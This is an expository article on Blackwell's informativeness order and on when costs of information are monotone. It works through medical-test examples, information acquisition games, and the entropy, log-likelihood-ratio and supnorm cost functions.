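# Monotone Costs of Information and Their Effects on Equilibrium in Games

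## What is an information experiment, and when is one more informative than another?

In economics and statistics, an information experiment is a rule that produces signals whose probabilities depend on some unknown fact. Blood tests, audits, and opinion polls are all examples. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one experiment counts as more informative than another, and economists still use his ranking. The ranking gained a new role after 2003, when the economist Christopher Sims began the study of rational inattention. In models of rational inattention, people choose which experiment to run, pay for it, and act on the result. Nearly all of these models assume that a more informative experiment never costs less. Though this assumption seems weak, it changes what people do when several of them learn and act together.

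### States, signals and posteriors

A patient either has a disease or does not, and a doctor doesn't know which. Economists call the unknown fact the *state*. The probabilities the doctor assigns to the possible states before she learns anything are her *prior*. An *experiment* gives the probability of each *signal* in each state. If there are finitely many states and signals, an experiment can be written as a matrix. *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (Cheng and Kim, 2026) uses one row per state and one column per signal, so each row sums to one. Suppose test A is right 80% of the time in both states.

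| Test A | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Ill | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Once the doctor sees the signal, Bayes' rule turns her prior into a *posterior*. She multiplies the prior probability of each state by the probability of the signal in that state, then divides by the total probability of the signal. If she began at even odds, a positive result raises her probability that the patient has the condition to (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8, and a negative one lowers it to 0.2. The posterior depends on the prior as well as the test. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) gives the example of a condition that 1% of people have and a test that is right 95% of the time. After a positive result, the patient is still probably healthy, since the chance of the condition is only about 16%.

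When the doctor's prior is 0.5, the two results of test A are equally likely, so her average posterior is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, the same as her prior. The average posterior equals the prior for every experiment and every prior, because someone who expected the evidence to raise her belief on average should already have raised it.

Conversely, if the prior gives every state some probability, any distribution of posteriors that averages back to the prior comes from some experiment. In that experiment, the probability of each signal in a given state is the posterior on that state, times the probability of that posterior, divided by the prior on that state. Suppose the doctor wants to be certain of illness a quarter of the time and to assign it a probability of one third otherwise. The formula gives a test C that is positive for half of the ill patients and none of the healthy ones. Theorists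 therefore often work directly with the distribution of posteriors instead of the matrix.

### Adding noise

We can make a worse test, B, from test A by leaving every positive result alone and flipping two coins for each negative result. If both coins come up heads, we record the result as positive, so each negative has a one-in-four chance of changing.

| Test B | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|
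| Healthy | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Ill | 0.15 | 0.85 |

Economists call this operation a *garbling*. It adds noise that depends only on the signal, not on the state. Experiment P is *Blackwell more informative* than Q if garbling P can produce Q. In matrix terms, Q = PM for some matrix M with nonnegative entries and rows that sum to one. Here M keeps a negative result negative with probability 3/4 and turns it positive with probability 1/4, and it always keeps a positive result positive. M is the same for the healthy and the ill, so it adds only noise.

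So A is more informative than B, even though B comes back positive for 85% of ill patients and A for only 80%. A doctor who dreads missing a case can still have a lower expected loss with B if she treats exactly the patients who test positive. Suppose she assigns a loss of 1 to treating a healthy patient and 10 to leaving an ill one untreated. If a patient is equally likely to be ill or healthy, her expected loss under this rule is 1.1 with A and 0.95 with B.

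But this doctor should ignore both tests. After a negative result from either one, the chance of illness is 0.2, so leaving the patient alone costs 2 in expectation and treating costs 0.8. She should therefore treat everybody, at an expected cost of 0.5. If L is the cost of a missed case, A does strictly better than B when L is between 1/4 and 4. Outside that range the doctor should act the same way whatever the result, so the tests tie.

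### Blackwell's theorem

What happened to the doctor is general. A *decision problem* is a set of actions together with a payoff for each action in each state. Blackwell's theorem, which *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) states in this form, is that three claims about experiments P and Q are equivalent:

1. Q is a garbling of P.
2. In every decision problem, a person who acts on P's signal can expect at least as high a payoff as she could by acting on Q's.
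3. The posteriors from P are a mean-preserving spread of the posteriors from Q. That is, one gets P's posteriors by replacing each of Q's with a lottery over beliefs that has the same average.

Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, showed that garbling lowers value in every decision problem, but he could prove the converse only for two states. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, credited Sherman and Stein with proving the converse for experiments with finitely many outcomes, gave a new proof, and extended the result to infinitely many outcomes.

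Garbling can't help, because someone with P's signal can add the noise herself and then do whatever she would have done with Q. The converse, that Q is a garbling of P if P is at least as valuable in every decision problem, is harder to prove. Liang presents a short argument in which the available actions are Q's signals. If no noise turns P into Q, then some pattern of behaviour is possible with Q but not with P. The patterns possible with P form a closed convex set, so a hyperplane separates that set from the impossible pattern. Using the hyperplane's coefficients as payoffs gives a decision problem in which the person with Q does strictly better.

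The two tests illustrate the claim about posteriors. At even odds, A leads to a posterior of 0.8 or 0.2 with equal chance, while B leads to 0.68 with probability 5/8 and to 0.2 with probability 3/8. A positive from B is a true A-positive four times in five and a converted negative one time in five, so its posterior is the average 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Separating those two cases, as A does, never makes the doctor worse off. Her best payoff, as a function of her belief, is the highest of several straight lines (one for each action). Such a function is convex, so its average never falls when her beliefs spread out around the same mean. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* notes that checking a single prior is enough, provided it gives every state positive probability.

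A more informative experiment is not always more useful, though. Suppose a doctor runs test A twice on the same patient, with independent errors. Two results are strictly more informative than one in Blackwell's sense. Yet if she starts at even odds and only wants to name the right state, she succeeds 80% of the time with either one result or two. When the results agree, she makes the same call she would have made after the first, and when they disagree, she is back at even odds. If she had to pay for the second run, she would do better to skip it.

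### Tests that nobody can rank

By the theorem, one experiment is at least as informative as another only if it is at least as useful in every decision problem, so many pairs of experiments cannot be ranked. Blackwell gave a simple rule for yes-or-no tests with two states. Starting from even odds, each test has two possible posteriors, and one test is at least as informative as another exactly when its posteriors enclose the other's. A's posteriors, 0.2 and 0.8, enclose B's. Test C has posteriors of one third and 1. A's lower posterior is below C's, but C's higher posterior is above A's, so neither test is more informative.

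Some doctors do better with test A and others with test C. If a doctor's loss is 1 for either mistake, her expected loss is 0.2 with test A and 0.25 with test C. If her loss is 5 for treating a healthy patient and still 1 for missing a case, test A is useless to her, since even a positive result leaves too much doubt to justify treatment. Her expected loss is then 0.5 with A and 0.25 with C.

Rankings are even easier to break when there are more than two states. Blackwell gave the example of a test that is positive with probability 0, 1/2 and 1 in three states. It is at least as informative as a yes-or-no test exactly when that test's probability of a positive in the middle state is the average of its probabilities in the outer two. An arbitrarily small change to the middle probability can therefore break the ranking. A cost function that respects Blackwell's order must assign a more informative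 test at least as high a cost as a less informative one, but it can order the costs of two unranked tests either way.

### Information in games

In a *game of incomplete information*, each player's payoff depends on the state and on everyone's actions. Each player sees a private signal from a fixed experiment and then acts. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player can raise her expected payoff by changing only her own strategy.

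In an *information acquisition game*, players choose their experiments. *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention* (Denti and Ravid, 2023) describes the game as follows. The state is drawn from the prior, and nobody sees it. All players simultaneously choose experiments from the ones feasible for them and pay the costs. Each player then privately sees her own signal and acts. Her payoff is what she earns from the actions and the state, minus the cost of her experiment. The solution is a Nash equilibrium in which a strategy specifies both which experiment to choose and how to act on its signals. If each player has only one feasible experiment and it is free, this is Harsanyi's game again.

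In Denti and Ravid's model, players choose their experiments *covertly*, meaning that no one sees which experiment another player has picked. When the others do see it, acquisition is *overt*. In both cases the signal itself can stay private. The distinction doesn't matter for someone acting alone, because there are no other players to react to the choice of experiment.

Free information can't hurt a lone decision maker because, as the statistician Leonard Savage put it, "the person is free to ignore the observation." This argument assumes that she chooses what is best given her beliefs, that her preferences don't change, and that she updates by Bayes' rule. In *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, Wheeler disputes that free information can't hurt people whose beliefs are ranges of probabilities, but the models here all use single probabilities.

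The argument fails in a game because other players respond to what they think she knows. Wheeler illustrates this with a game from economist Martin Osborne's textbook, shown below with a free parameter set to 1/4. Row chooses Top or Bottom, Column chooses Left, Middle or Right, and the two states are equally likely. Each cell lists Row's payoff first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
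| State 1, Top | 1, 0.5 | 1, 0 | 1, 0.75 |
| State 1, Bottom | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |
| State 2, Top | 1, 0.5 | 1, 0.75 | 1, 0 |
| State 2, Bottom | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

If neither player knows the state, Column's best action is Left, whatever Row does. Against Bottom, Left gives her 2 for certain, while Middle and Right each give her 1.5 on average, and Left is also better against Top. Row's best response to Left is Bottom, so each player gets 2. Now let Column learn the state, and let Row know that she has. Her best action is then Right in state 1 and Middle in state 2, whatever Row does. Since she never plays Left, Row switches to Top, and he gets 1 while she gets 0.75.

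Column would like to promise to ignore what she knows, but Row would have no reason to believe her. Her knowledge hurts her only because Row reacts to it. If he kept playing Bottom, it would raise her payoff from 2 to 3. As Denti and Ravid point out, Blackwell's theorem still holds in games in a limited sense, since a more informative experiment helps a player as long as the others' behaviour stays fixed. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) describes the same effect between two firms. A firm that sees its rival's output before choosing its own can end up worse off than if both had chosen at once, because the rival, knowing that it is being watched, produces more and the firm responds by cutting back.

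Whether acquisition is covert matters here. Suppose the only experiment Column can buy reveals the state fully, at a price c. If the purchase is overt, she refuses it even if c = 0, Row sees her refusal, and both get 2. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022), in *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure*, call the power a player gains from being watched in this way a form of partial commitment.

If Row can't see whether Column buys information, she can't show him that she hasn't. Knowing the state is worth 1 to her if Row plays Bottom and 0.25 if he plays Top. If the price c is below 0.25, she buys whatever he does, so he plays Top and she gets 0.75 − c. If c is above 1, she never buys, and both players again get 2. If c is between 0.25 and 1, both players randomise in the only equilibrium. Column buys half the time and her expected payoff is 2c, so a higher price makes her better off even though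 she is the only player who might buy information.

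## What makes a cost function monotone, and how can it be checked?

A cost function assigns a cost, in money, time or effort, to every experiment. The function is *monotone* if an experiment never costs less than any garbling of it. It is *strictly monotone* if, in addition, a strictly more informative experiment always costs strictly more. A clinic that charges $10 for any test, however uninformative, has a monotone cost function but not a strictly monotone one. If two experiments are garblings of each other, a monotone function must assign them the same cost, because neither may cost less than the other.

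### Why a better test should not be cheaper

Suppose test A from the previous section sells for $10 and test B for $12. A trader can buy A, add the coin flips that turn it into B, and sell the result as test B. Her customers get what they paid for and she keeps $2 per patient, so these prices can't last. The same argument works without a market, because a doctor who wants B can run A and flip the coins herself.

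This requires that adding noise be free and that the person who wants B be content with a B made from A. A doctor deciding alone always is, because seeing A's result first does her no harm. In the game above, Column would need the trader to add the noise, because if she saw the state before adding it herself, she couldn't convince Row that she didn't know the state.

Economists also defend monotonicity by arguing that people get information in the least costly way. In *The Cost of Information*, Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2019) define the *lower envelope* of a cost function, which assigns each experiment the lowest cost of producing an equally informative one. Someone who chooses well never incurs more than this cost, so a modeller loses nothing by using the envelope as the cost function. Equally informative experiments then cost the same. Pomatto and colleagues assume only this property,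 not full monotonicity, but the cost function they derive from it and three further axioms is monotone.

The envelope becomes fully monotone if we let the buyer pick the cheapest experiment that is *at least* as informative as the one she wants. A less informative target gives her more experiments to choose from, so it never costs her more. With the prices above, B then costs $10. *The Indirect Cost of Information* (2018) also concludes that monotonicity holds trivially if people can throw information away for free.

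Monotonicity restricts only the order of costs, so if a cost function is monotone, its square is too. Running test A twice must cost at least as much as running it once, but the second run could be free or cost a hundred times as much as the first.

### Checking one experiment at a time

To verify monotonicity from the definition, one would have to compare every experiment with all of its garblings. Cheng and Kim, in the November 2026 version of their paper, replace this with a check on derivatives. Take an experiment, pick one of its signals, and with a small probability ε report some other signal instead. Such a *signal replacement* is the simplest kind of garbling. Here is what it does to an experiment that reports "high" with probability 0.2 in the low state and 0.7 in the high state:

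| | Report "low" | Report "high" |
|---|---|---|
| Low state | 0.8 − 0.8ε | 0.2 + 0.8ε |
| High state | 0.3 − 0.3ε | 0.7 + 0.3ε |

A fraction ε of the "low" column has moved into the "high" column. The check uses the rate at which the cost changes as ε rises from zero, which is the directional derivative of the cost in the direction of the replacement. If a replacement turns signal j into signal k, and P<sub>ij</sub> is the probability of signal j in state i, this rate is the sum over states of P<sub>ij</sub> × (∂C/∂P<sub>ik</sub> − ∂C/∂P<sub>ij</sub>). If the cost is monotone, the rate can't be positive.

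Let f₁ and f₂ be the probabilities of "high" in the low and the high state, and let the cost be (f₂ − f₁)². In the table, f₁ = 0.2 and f₂ = 0.7, so the cost is 0.25. Replacing "low" with "high" raises f₁ at rate 0.8 and f₂ at rate 0.3, so the gap f₂ − f₁ shrinks at rate 0.5 and the cost changes at rate 2 × 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.5. Replacing "high" with "low" lowers f₁ at rate 0.2 and f₂ at rate 0.7, so the gap again shrinks at rate 0.5 and the cost changes at rate −0.5. This checks only one matrix, but the same algebra shows that both replacements change the cost at rate −2(f₂ − f₁)² at every experiment.

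Relabelling the signals or randomly splitting one of them leaves the information unchanged, so a monotone cost must also stay the same. An example of a split is flipping a coin after every "high" and recording "high, heads" or "high, tails". Adding a signal that never occurs also counts as a split.

Cheng and Kim prove in their Theorem 1 that these conditions are enough for costs that are continuous and differentiable and that apply to every experiment with finitely many signals. Such a cost is monotone if and only if relabelling and splitting leave it unchanged and no signal replacement raises it. The "only if" half is immediate, since a replacement is a garbling. For the other half, suppose that Q is a garbling of P, as test B is of test A.

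1. Give the two experiments separate labels, so that A reports "A-negative" or "A-positive" and B reports "B-negative" or "B-positive". Each experiment now has two labels that it never uses, which doesn't affect its cost.
2. For each t between 0 and 1, build an experiment that reports A's result under A's labels with probability 1 − t, and otherwise garbles it and reports it under B's labels. At t = 0 this is A, and at t = 1 it is B. Halfway, the four labels have probabilities 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 for a healthy patient and 0.1, 0.4, 0.075 and 0.425 for an ill one.
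3. Increase t a little. Some of the A-negatives turn into B-negatives and B-positives in the ratio three to one, and some of the A-positives turn into B-positives. Each of these moves is a signal replacement, carried out at a positive rate.
4. By assumption no replacement raises the cost, so the cost never rises as t goes from 0 to 1. Hence B costs no more than A.

The derivatives in this argument require every probability in P and Q to be positive. Cheng and Kim handle zeros by approximating P and Q with experiments whose probabilities are all positive and using the continuity of the cost.

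The extra labels are needed because small replacements can't always connect two experiments without them. Suppose there are three states. One experiment reveals the state, and another reports the true state 80% of the time and the next state in a cycle (1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 1) otherwise. Cheng and Kim show that no experiment with only three signals lies strictly between these two in informativeness, so a path of small replacements can't lead from one to the other using three signals. With six labels, the straight path connects them.

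If the cost applies only to experiments with a fixed number of signals, another condition is needed. A cost is *quasiconvex* if running one of two experiments at random, without disclosing which, never costs more than the costlier one. For quasiconvex costs, the replacement condition and invariance to relabelling are together again equivalent to monotonicity.

### Costs that add up over signals

Most costs in applied work are *likelihood-separable*, meaning that they apply some function ψ to each signal's column of the matrix, add the results, and add a constant. Such a cost is monotone if and only if ψ is *sublinear*, which means that scaling a column scales ψ by the same factor, and that ψ of the sum of two columns is at most the sum of their separate values.

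Both parts of sublinearity correspond to operations on an experiment. Splitting a signal divides its column into proportional pieces, and scaling guarantees that the pieces together cost the same as the original. Merging two signals adds their columns, which must not raise the cost. Conversely, if ψ is sublinear, moving a fraction ε of column j into column k lowers column j's term by εψ(column j) and raises column k's term by at most that amount, so the total cost does not rise.

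The simplest sublinear ψ is the largest entry of the column. If the constant is −1, so that useless experiments cost 0, test A costs 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 and test B costs 0.6 + 0.85 − 1 = 0.45. Two independent runs of A also cost 0.6, even though they are strictly more informative than one, so this cost is monotone but not strictly monotone. Squaring the largest entry would break the scaling rule. The sum over columns would be 1 for an experiment with a single signal and 0.5 for a coin flip, although neither carries any information.

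Other costs equal the expected value of some function v of the posterior, minus v at the prior. Replacing signal j by signal k with a small probability takes probability away from j's posterior and pulls k's posterior towards j's. This doesn't raise the cost if, at j's posterior, v lies on or above its tangent at k's posterior. That condition holds for every pair of posteriors exactly when v is convex, which is why economists include convexity in the definition of a *posterior-separable* cost. The entropy cost is posterior-separable, with v equal to minus the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. This v is strictly convex, so the entropy cost is strictly monotone whenever the prior gives every state positive probability.

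The two families coincide at any one such prior, as long as useless experiments are free. Applying ψ to the posterior probabilities, each divided by the prior probability of the same state, gives a suitable v. The families differ when the prior changes.

### Costs that fail, and an odd one that passes

A simple cost function can fail the check. Suppose an experiment costs the square of the probability that it reports "high" in the high state. The experiment in the table costs 0.7² = 0.49. Replacing a small fraction of "low" reports with "high" raises that probability at rate 0.3, so the cost rises at rate 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42 even though the experiment becomes less informative. An experiment that always reports "high" provides no information but costs 1.

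This cost comes from *Bargaining and Information Acquisition* (Chatterjee, Dong and Hoshino, 2025), which studies a seller who knows whether the buyer's value for an object is high or low and makes a single offer. After seeing the price, the buyer can pay for information that either confirms the high value or reveals nothing. Within that family of experiments, confirming more often is always more informative, so the squared probability is monotone. It stops being monotone only when applied to experiments that can report "high" by mistake.

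In an earlier version of their paper, Cheng and Kim repaired the cost by making it proportional to (f₂ − f₁)², which agrees with the original when f₁ = 0, and let the buyer choose any experiment. Chatterjee and colleagues had found that as information becomes nearly free, the buyer gets the whole surplus without buying any information. With the repaired cost, there are also equilibria in which she pays to learn, however low the cost of learning. These equilibria vanish if the cost is proportional to |f₂ − f₁| instead. Both types of seller then charge the same price, which is close to the low value when information is cheap, and she accepts without learning anything. The two costs rank all experiments identically, since one is the square of the other up to a constant, so the equilibria differ because the costs rise at different rates.

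Cheng and Kim also examine a cost that Fosgerau and colleagues proposed in 2020 to explain choices among options grouped into nests. Each signal belongs to a nest, and the cost is a weighted average of the entropy cost of the full signal and the entropy cost of learning only its nest. In one example, two states are equally likely, and the probability of the second state is 0.25 after signal 1, 0.65 after signal 2 and 0.68 after signal 3. Signals 1 and 2 share a nest, and signal 3 has its own. Occasionally replacing signal 2 with signal 3 loses very little of the information in the full signal, because the two mean almost the same thing. But it makes the nests more revealing, because signal 2 pointed the opposite way from signal 1, with which it shared a nest. With equal weights, the cost rises at a rate of about 0.015, which violates monotonicity. Fosgerau and colleagues already knew that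 relabelling could break monotonicity here. In the new calculation, monotonicity fails even among experiments that differ only slightly.

With two states and two signals, Blackwell's rule about enclosed posteriors lets us check monotonicity without derivatives. If the signals are labeled so that f₂ is at least f₁, one experiment's posteriors enclose another's exactly when its ratios f₂/f₁ and (1 − f₁)/(1 − f₂) are both at least as large as the other's. A cost is therefore monotone if and only if it never falls when one ratio rises and the other stays fixed.

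By this rule, the smaller of the two ratios, min{f₂/f₁, (1 − f₁)/(1 − f₂)}, is a monotone cost, but it isn't quasiconvex. Test C, which is positive for half of the ill and none of the healthy, has a cost of 2. So does its mirror image, which is positive for all of the ill and half of the healthy. If a coin flip decides which of the two to run and only the result is reported, the combined test is right 75% of the time in both states and has a cost of 3, whereas a quasiconvex cost would be at most 2.

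So a monotone cost can still allow arbitrage. The trader who turned A into B could make the 75% test for 2 and sell it for 3. Ruling this out requires the further assumption that people can randomise over experiments as well as add noise to them. Pomatto and colleagues use the same reasoning for an experiment that sometimes fails to produce a result. If it works half the time, it shouldn't cost more than half as much as one that always works, because anyone could flip a coin and run the reliable one only on heads.

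### When higher actions suit higher states

Blackwell's order is strict because it covers every decision problem. Many real problems have more structure; for example, the best dose is larger for a sicker patient. In 1988 the statistician Erich Lehmann proposed an order for problems like this, where the best action rises with the state. It applies to experiments in which a higher signal always shifts the odds towards higher states. One such experiment is *Lehmann more informative* than another if, for every two neighbouring states, it is Blackwell more informative when the state is known to be one of those two.

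Blackwell's three-state example shows that Lehmann's order can rank tests that Blackwell's order cannot. One test is positive with probability 0, 0.5 and 1 for mild, moderate and severe illness, and a cruder test is positive with probability 0.25, b and 0.75. Blackwell's order ranks the cruder test lower only if b is exactly 0.5, while Lehmann's order ranks it lower for any b between 0.375 and 0.625.

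A cost is *Lehmann monotone* if it never falls when an experiment becomes Lehmann more informative. This is stronger than ordinary monotonicity because it restricts more pairs of experiments. If b is 0.45, an ordinary monotone cost function can assign any cost to the cruder test, but a Lehmann monotone one can't assign it a higher cost than the other test. With only two states, the two orders agree.

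We can't use the trader to justify the stronger requirement. To turn the better test into the cruder one when b is 0.45, she would have to add noise that depends on how ill the patient is, which she doesn't know. Cheng and Kim's check for Lehmann monotonicity uses this kind of noise. A *reverse signal replacement* moves a signal one step up only in states at or below some cutoff, or one step down only in states at or above some cutoff. A continuous and differentiable cost is Lehmann monotone if and only if splitting leaves it unchanged and no reverse signal replacement raises it. The proof can't follow a straight path between two experiments, because a mixture of two experiments with well-ordered signals may not have well-ordered signals itself. Cheng and Kim instead construct a path that bends so that every experiment on it has well-ordered signals.

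The entropy cost passes the test at every prior that gives all states positive probability. Another popular posterior-separable cost, based on *residual variance*, does not. It measures uncertainty by the sum of q(1 − q) over the states, where q is the probability of each state. Suppose one person's beliefs about mild, moderate and severe illness are (0.45, 0.5, 0.05) and another's are (0.05, 0.85, 0.1). The second person leans more towards severe illness, so definite news that the illness is severe should count for more to the first. Under the entropy cost, the news counts for minus the logarithm of the earlier probability of severe illness, which is 3.0 for the first person and 2.3 for the second. Under residual variance, it counts for the squared distance between the old belief and the new one, which is 1.355 for the first person and 1.535 for the second.

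Some sublinear costs also fail to be Lehmann monotone. Cheng and Kim take ψ(x) = √(10(s² + x₂² + x₃²)), where x is a column with one entry for each of three states and s is the sum of its entries. In their example, one signal has probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 in the three states, and the next signal up has probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3. If probability moves from the lower signal to the higher one in only the lowest state, the cost rises at rate 0.1 × (8/√8.9 − 5/√3.5), or about 0.0009. Any increase here, however small, violates Lehmann monotonicity. Weighted p-norms, which raise the entries to a power p above 1, add them up with weights, and take the p-th root, are both sublinear and Lehmann monotone.

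Other orders also rank more pairs of experiments than Blackwell's. Chen (2025), in *Experiments in the Linear Convex Order*, proposes two, designed for decisions between two actions and for collections of such decisions. Cheng and Kim leave open whether small changes to the signals can generate an order of this kind. If they can, derivatives could be used to check whether a cost function is monotone in that order.

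## Which cost functions are used, and what does each one assume?

Monotonicity alone restricts costs too little to give a model sharp predictions. Economists therefore have to choose a specific cost function, and most choose from a short list.

### The entropy cost

Most work on rational inattention uses the entropy cost, which Sims introduced in 2003. For a belief p, Shannon entropy is H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is zero for someone who is certain and highest when all states are equally likely. The cost of an experiment is

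C = λ × (H(prior) − expected H(posterior)),

where λ is the price of one unit of uncertainty removed. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*. At even odds H is log 2, or 0.693. After either result of test A the doctor's belief is 0.8 or 0.2, where H is 0.500, so the test costs 0.193λ.

Sims wanted to model the effort of taking in information, and in his approach a signal costs more if it is harder to encode. The formula became popular largely because it makes models easy to solve. In 2015 Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay derived the behaviour it implies, which Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto (2025), in *Modeling information acquisition*, restate as a modified version of the logit rule from the study of consumer choice:

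P(a in state i) = P(a) e^{u(a,i)/λ} / Σ_b P(b) e^{u(b,i)/λ}.

Here u(a,i) is the payoff from action a in state i, and P(a) is the overall probability of a, which comes from a smaller optimisation problem.

Suppose the doctor earns 1 for naming the right state and nothing otherwise, and let λ be 0.72, so that e^{1/λ} is 4. At even odds she names each state half the time, and the rule gives an accuracy of 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. She is free to choose any experiment, and she picks one exactly as good as test A. If only 30% of her patients are ill, she calls one patient in six ill. Under the rule, she recognises (1/6 × 4)/(1/6 × 4 + 5/6 × 1) = 4/9 of the ill patients. She could catch more of them, but it isn't worth the extra attention.

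The rule's main weakness is that states enter it only through payoffs. Pomatto and colleagues describe a task in which people see 100 red and blue dots and win a prize for saying which colour is more common. If every possible number of blue dots is equally likely, the entropy cost predicts the same accuracy with 51 blue dots as with 99, because the prize is the same. In real perception tasks, accuracy rises smoothly as the difference between the two counts grows.

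### The posterior-separable class

Replacing minus the entropy with any other convex function v gives the wider class of posterior-separable costs. Beyond monotonicity, these costs assume only that if a coin flip decides which of two experiments to run, and the doctor knows which one she got, the combination costs exactly the average of the two.

This linearity makes the models tractable, but it also restricts behaviour. Tommaso Denti showed that someone facing n states never needs more than n actions. *Convex Cost of Information via Statistical Divergence* (Bordoli and Iijima, 2025) examines this result in a small example with two equally likely states, where a person can guess the state for a prize or take a safe payment. Her best experiment can be found by plotting her best payoff minus v against her belief, then finding the highest straight line that joins points of the curve on either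 side of the prior. Two points fix a line, so she is willing to use a third action only if the payoffs happen to put a third point on the same line. For any given safe payment, this happens for at most one size of prize, but many laboratory subjects use all three actions.

The freedom to choose v helps with the dots. Bloedel and colleagues propose *nested Shannon entropy*, in which the modeller sorts similar states into groups, and the cost describes someone who first learns which group the state is in and then learns about the states within it. Here v is convex and the cost is monotone, unlike the cost of Fosgerau and colleagues, which groups signals rather than states and failed the monotonicity check. *Rational Inattention and Perceptual Distance* (2019) uses axioms about the cost of finding the state through a series of yes-or-no questions. The cost of a noisy experiment is the amount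 by which it lowers the remaining cost of finding the state.

### The log-likelihood-ratio cost

Pomatto and colleagues set out to price the production of information instead of its processing. Rational inattention models the effort of a newspaper's readers, while their cost is meant for what the newspaper spends to get the story. They assume four things:

1. Equally informative experiments cost the same.
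2. Running two independent experiments costs the sum of their costs.
3. An experiment that works with probability α, and otherwise yields nothing, costs α times as much as one that always works.
4. The cost is continuous, so experiments that produce nearly the same evidence have nearly the same cost.

Only one family of formulas satisfies all four:

C = Σ β_ij × Σ_s P(s in state i) × log [P(s in state i) / P(s in state j)],

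where the first sum runs over all ordered pairs of different states. The logarithm is the *log-likelihood ratio* of a signal, and it measures how strongly the signal favours i over j. The inner sum, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average strength of the evidence for i over j when i is true. The weight β_ij is the price of making that evidence stronger. With test A, a positive result is four times as likely for an ill patient as for a healthy one. The evidence therefore has strength log 4 in the right direction 80% of the time and in the wrong direction 20% of the time, for an average of 0.6 × log 4 = 0.83. Counting both directions with weights of 1, test A costs 1.66.

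These mild axioms leave surprisingly little choice of cost function. The average log-likelihood ratio adds up over independent experiments, and it is proportional to α when an experiment works only with probability α. The variance of the ratio has only the first property, and the average of its square has only the second. Pomatto and colleagues show that, given continuity, the cost can't depend on anything other than the average. They add in their online appendix that the resulting cost is strictly monotone if every weight is positive.

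The additivity assumption rules out fixed costs. Running a useless experiment twice is as informative as running it once, so both must cost the same. Additivity also makes running it twice cost double, so the cost must be zero. This excludes the clinic that charges $10 for any test, even a useless one. Additivity also means that surveying 100 customers costs ten times as much as surveying 10, which is wrong if most of the expense is in setting up the survey.

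The third assumption is easier to defend for someone who can learn in steps. An experiment that works half the time shouldn't cost more than half as much as a reliable one, by the coin-flip argument in the last section. It shouldn't cost less than half either, because she could then repeat it until it worked. That would take two tries on average, so its average total cost would be lower than the cost of the reliable experiment.

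The weights let a modeller say which states are hard to tell apart, but if the state is GDP per head in whole dollars from 20,000 to 80,000, there are 3.6 billion weights to choose. For states that are numbers, Pomatto and colleagues also assume that the difficulty of telling two states apart depends only on the distance between them, and that a measurement with a standard normal error costs the same whatever the set of possible states. The weight for states i and j must then be proportional to 1/(i − j)². Finding out with a given accuracy whether GDP per head is even or odd then costs more than 6,000 times as much as finding out whether it is above 50,000. Under the entropy cost with a uniform prior, the two questions cost the same. Equal costs are reasonable for a reader of published statistics, who sees the last digit as easily as the first, but not for the statisticians who estimate the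 number.

The weights can also differ by direction. Pomatto and colleagues use Karl Popper's example, the claim that all swans are white. A single black swan refutes it, but no number of white ones proves it. They compare an experiment that has a small chance ε of refuting the claim if it is false with one that has the same chance of establishing it if it is true. If only evidence for the claim is costly, the second experiment costs about log(1/ε) times as much as the first, a ratio that grows without limit as ε shrinks. If the claim is equally likely to be true or false, the entropy cost is the same for both experiments, whatever ε is.

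### Costs based on the gap between states

Some applied models use simpler formulas without logarithms. For a test with two results and two states, the *absolute-linear* cost is |f₂ − f₁|, the difference between the chances of a positive result in the two states, and the *quadratic* cost is the square of this difference. For tests with more results, one can use the largest such difference for any set of results. The *supnorm* cost, the last section's simplest example of a monotone cost, adds the largest entry in each column and subtracts 1. With two states, it equals the absolute-linear cost.

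The supnorm cost is n × g − 1, where g is the probability that someone who starts with n equally likely states guesses correctly by picking the likeliest one after seeing the signal. The cost therefore depends on how useful the experiment is for this one decision, and information that doesn't improve the guess adds nothing to the cost, however useful it might be for other decisions.

### The same tests under each formula

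The table gives the cost of four experiments at even prior odds, with every scale constant set to 1. Test C is positive for half of the ill patients and none of the healthy ones.

| Cost | Test A | Two runs of A | Test C | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.193 | 0.319 | 0.216 | 0.693 |
| Log-likelihood-ratio | 1.66 | 3.33 | infinite | infinite |
| Absolute-linear and supnorm | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 |
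| Quadratic | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 1 |

Costs can be compared only within a row, because each formula has its own units. Tests A and C are unranked, so the formulas can differ on which one costs more, and some give A the higher cost while others give it to C.

Under the log-likelihood-ratio cost, the second run of test A costs as much as the first, which suits a laboratory that pays for each sample. Under the entropy cost, the second run costs 0.126, about two thirds as much as the first, because the first result already reveals part of what the second would. *Arbitrage-free Data Pricing* (2026) proves that two independent experiments never cost more together than separately under the entropy cost. Under the absolute-linear cost, the second run is free, even for a doctor whose priorities make it useful to her.

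Reaching certainty costs 3.6 times as much as one run of A under the entropy cost and infinitely much under the log-likelihood-ratio cost. Suppose the doctor keeps running test A on an ill patient. Each run adds 0.83 on average to the logarithm of her odds, so multiplying the odds by ten takes about 2.8 more runs, whatever the odds already are. Under the log-likelihood-ratio cost, every run costs the same, so the total grows without limit. Under the entropy cost, a run costs only as much as the uncertainty it removes, and little is left once the doctor is nearly sure. All the runs after the second, however many there are, cost 0.374 in total.

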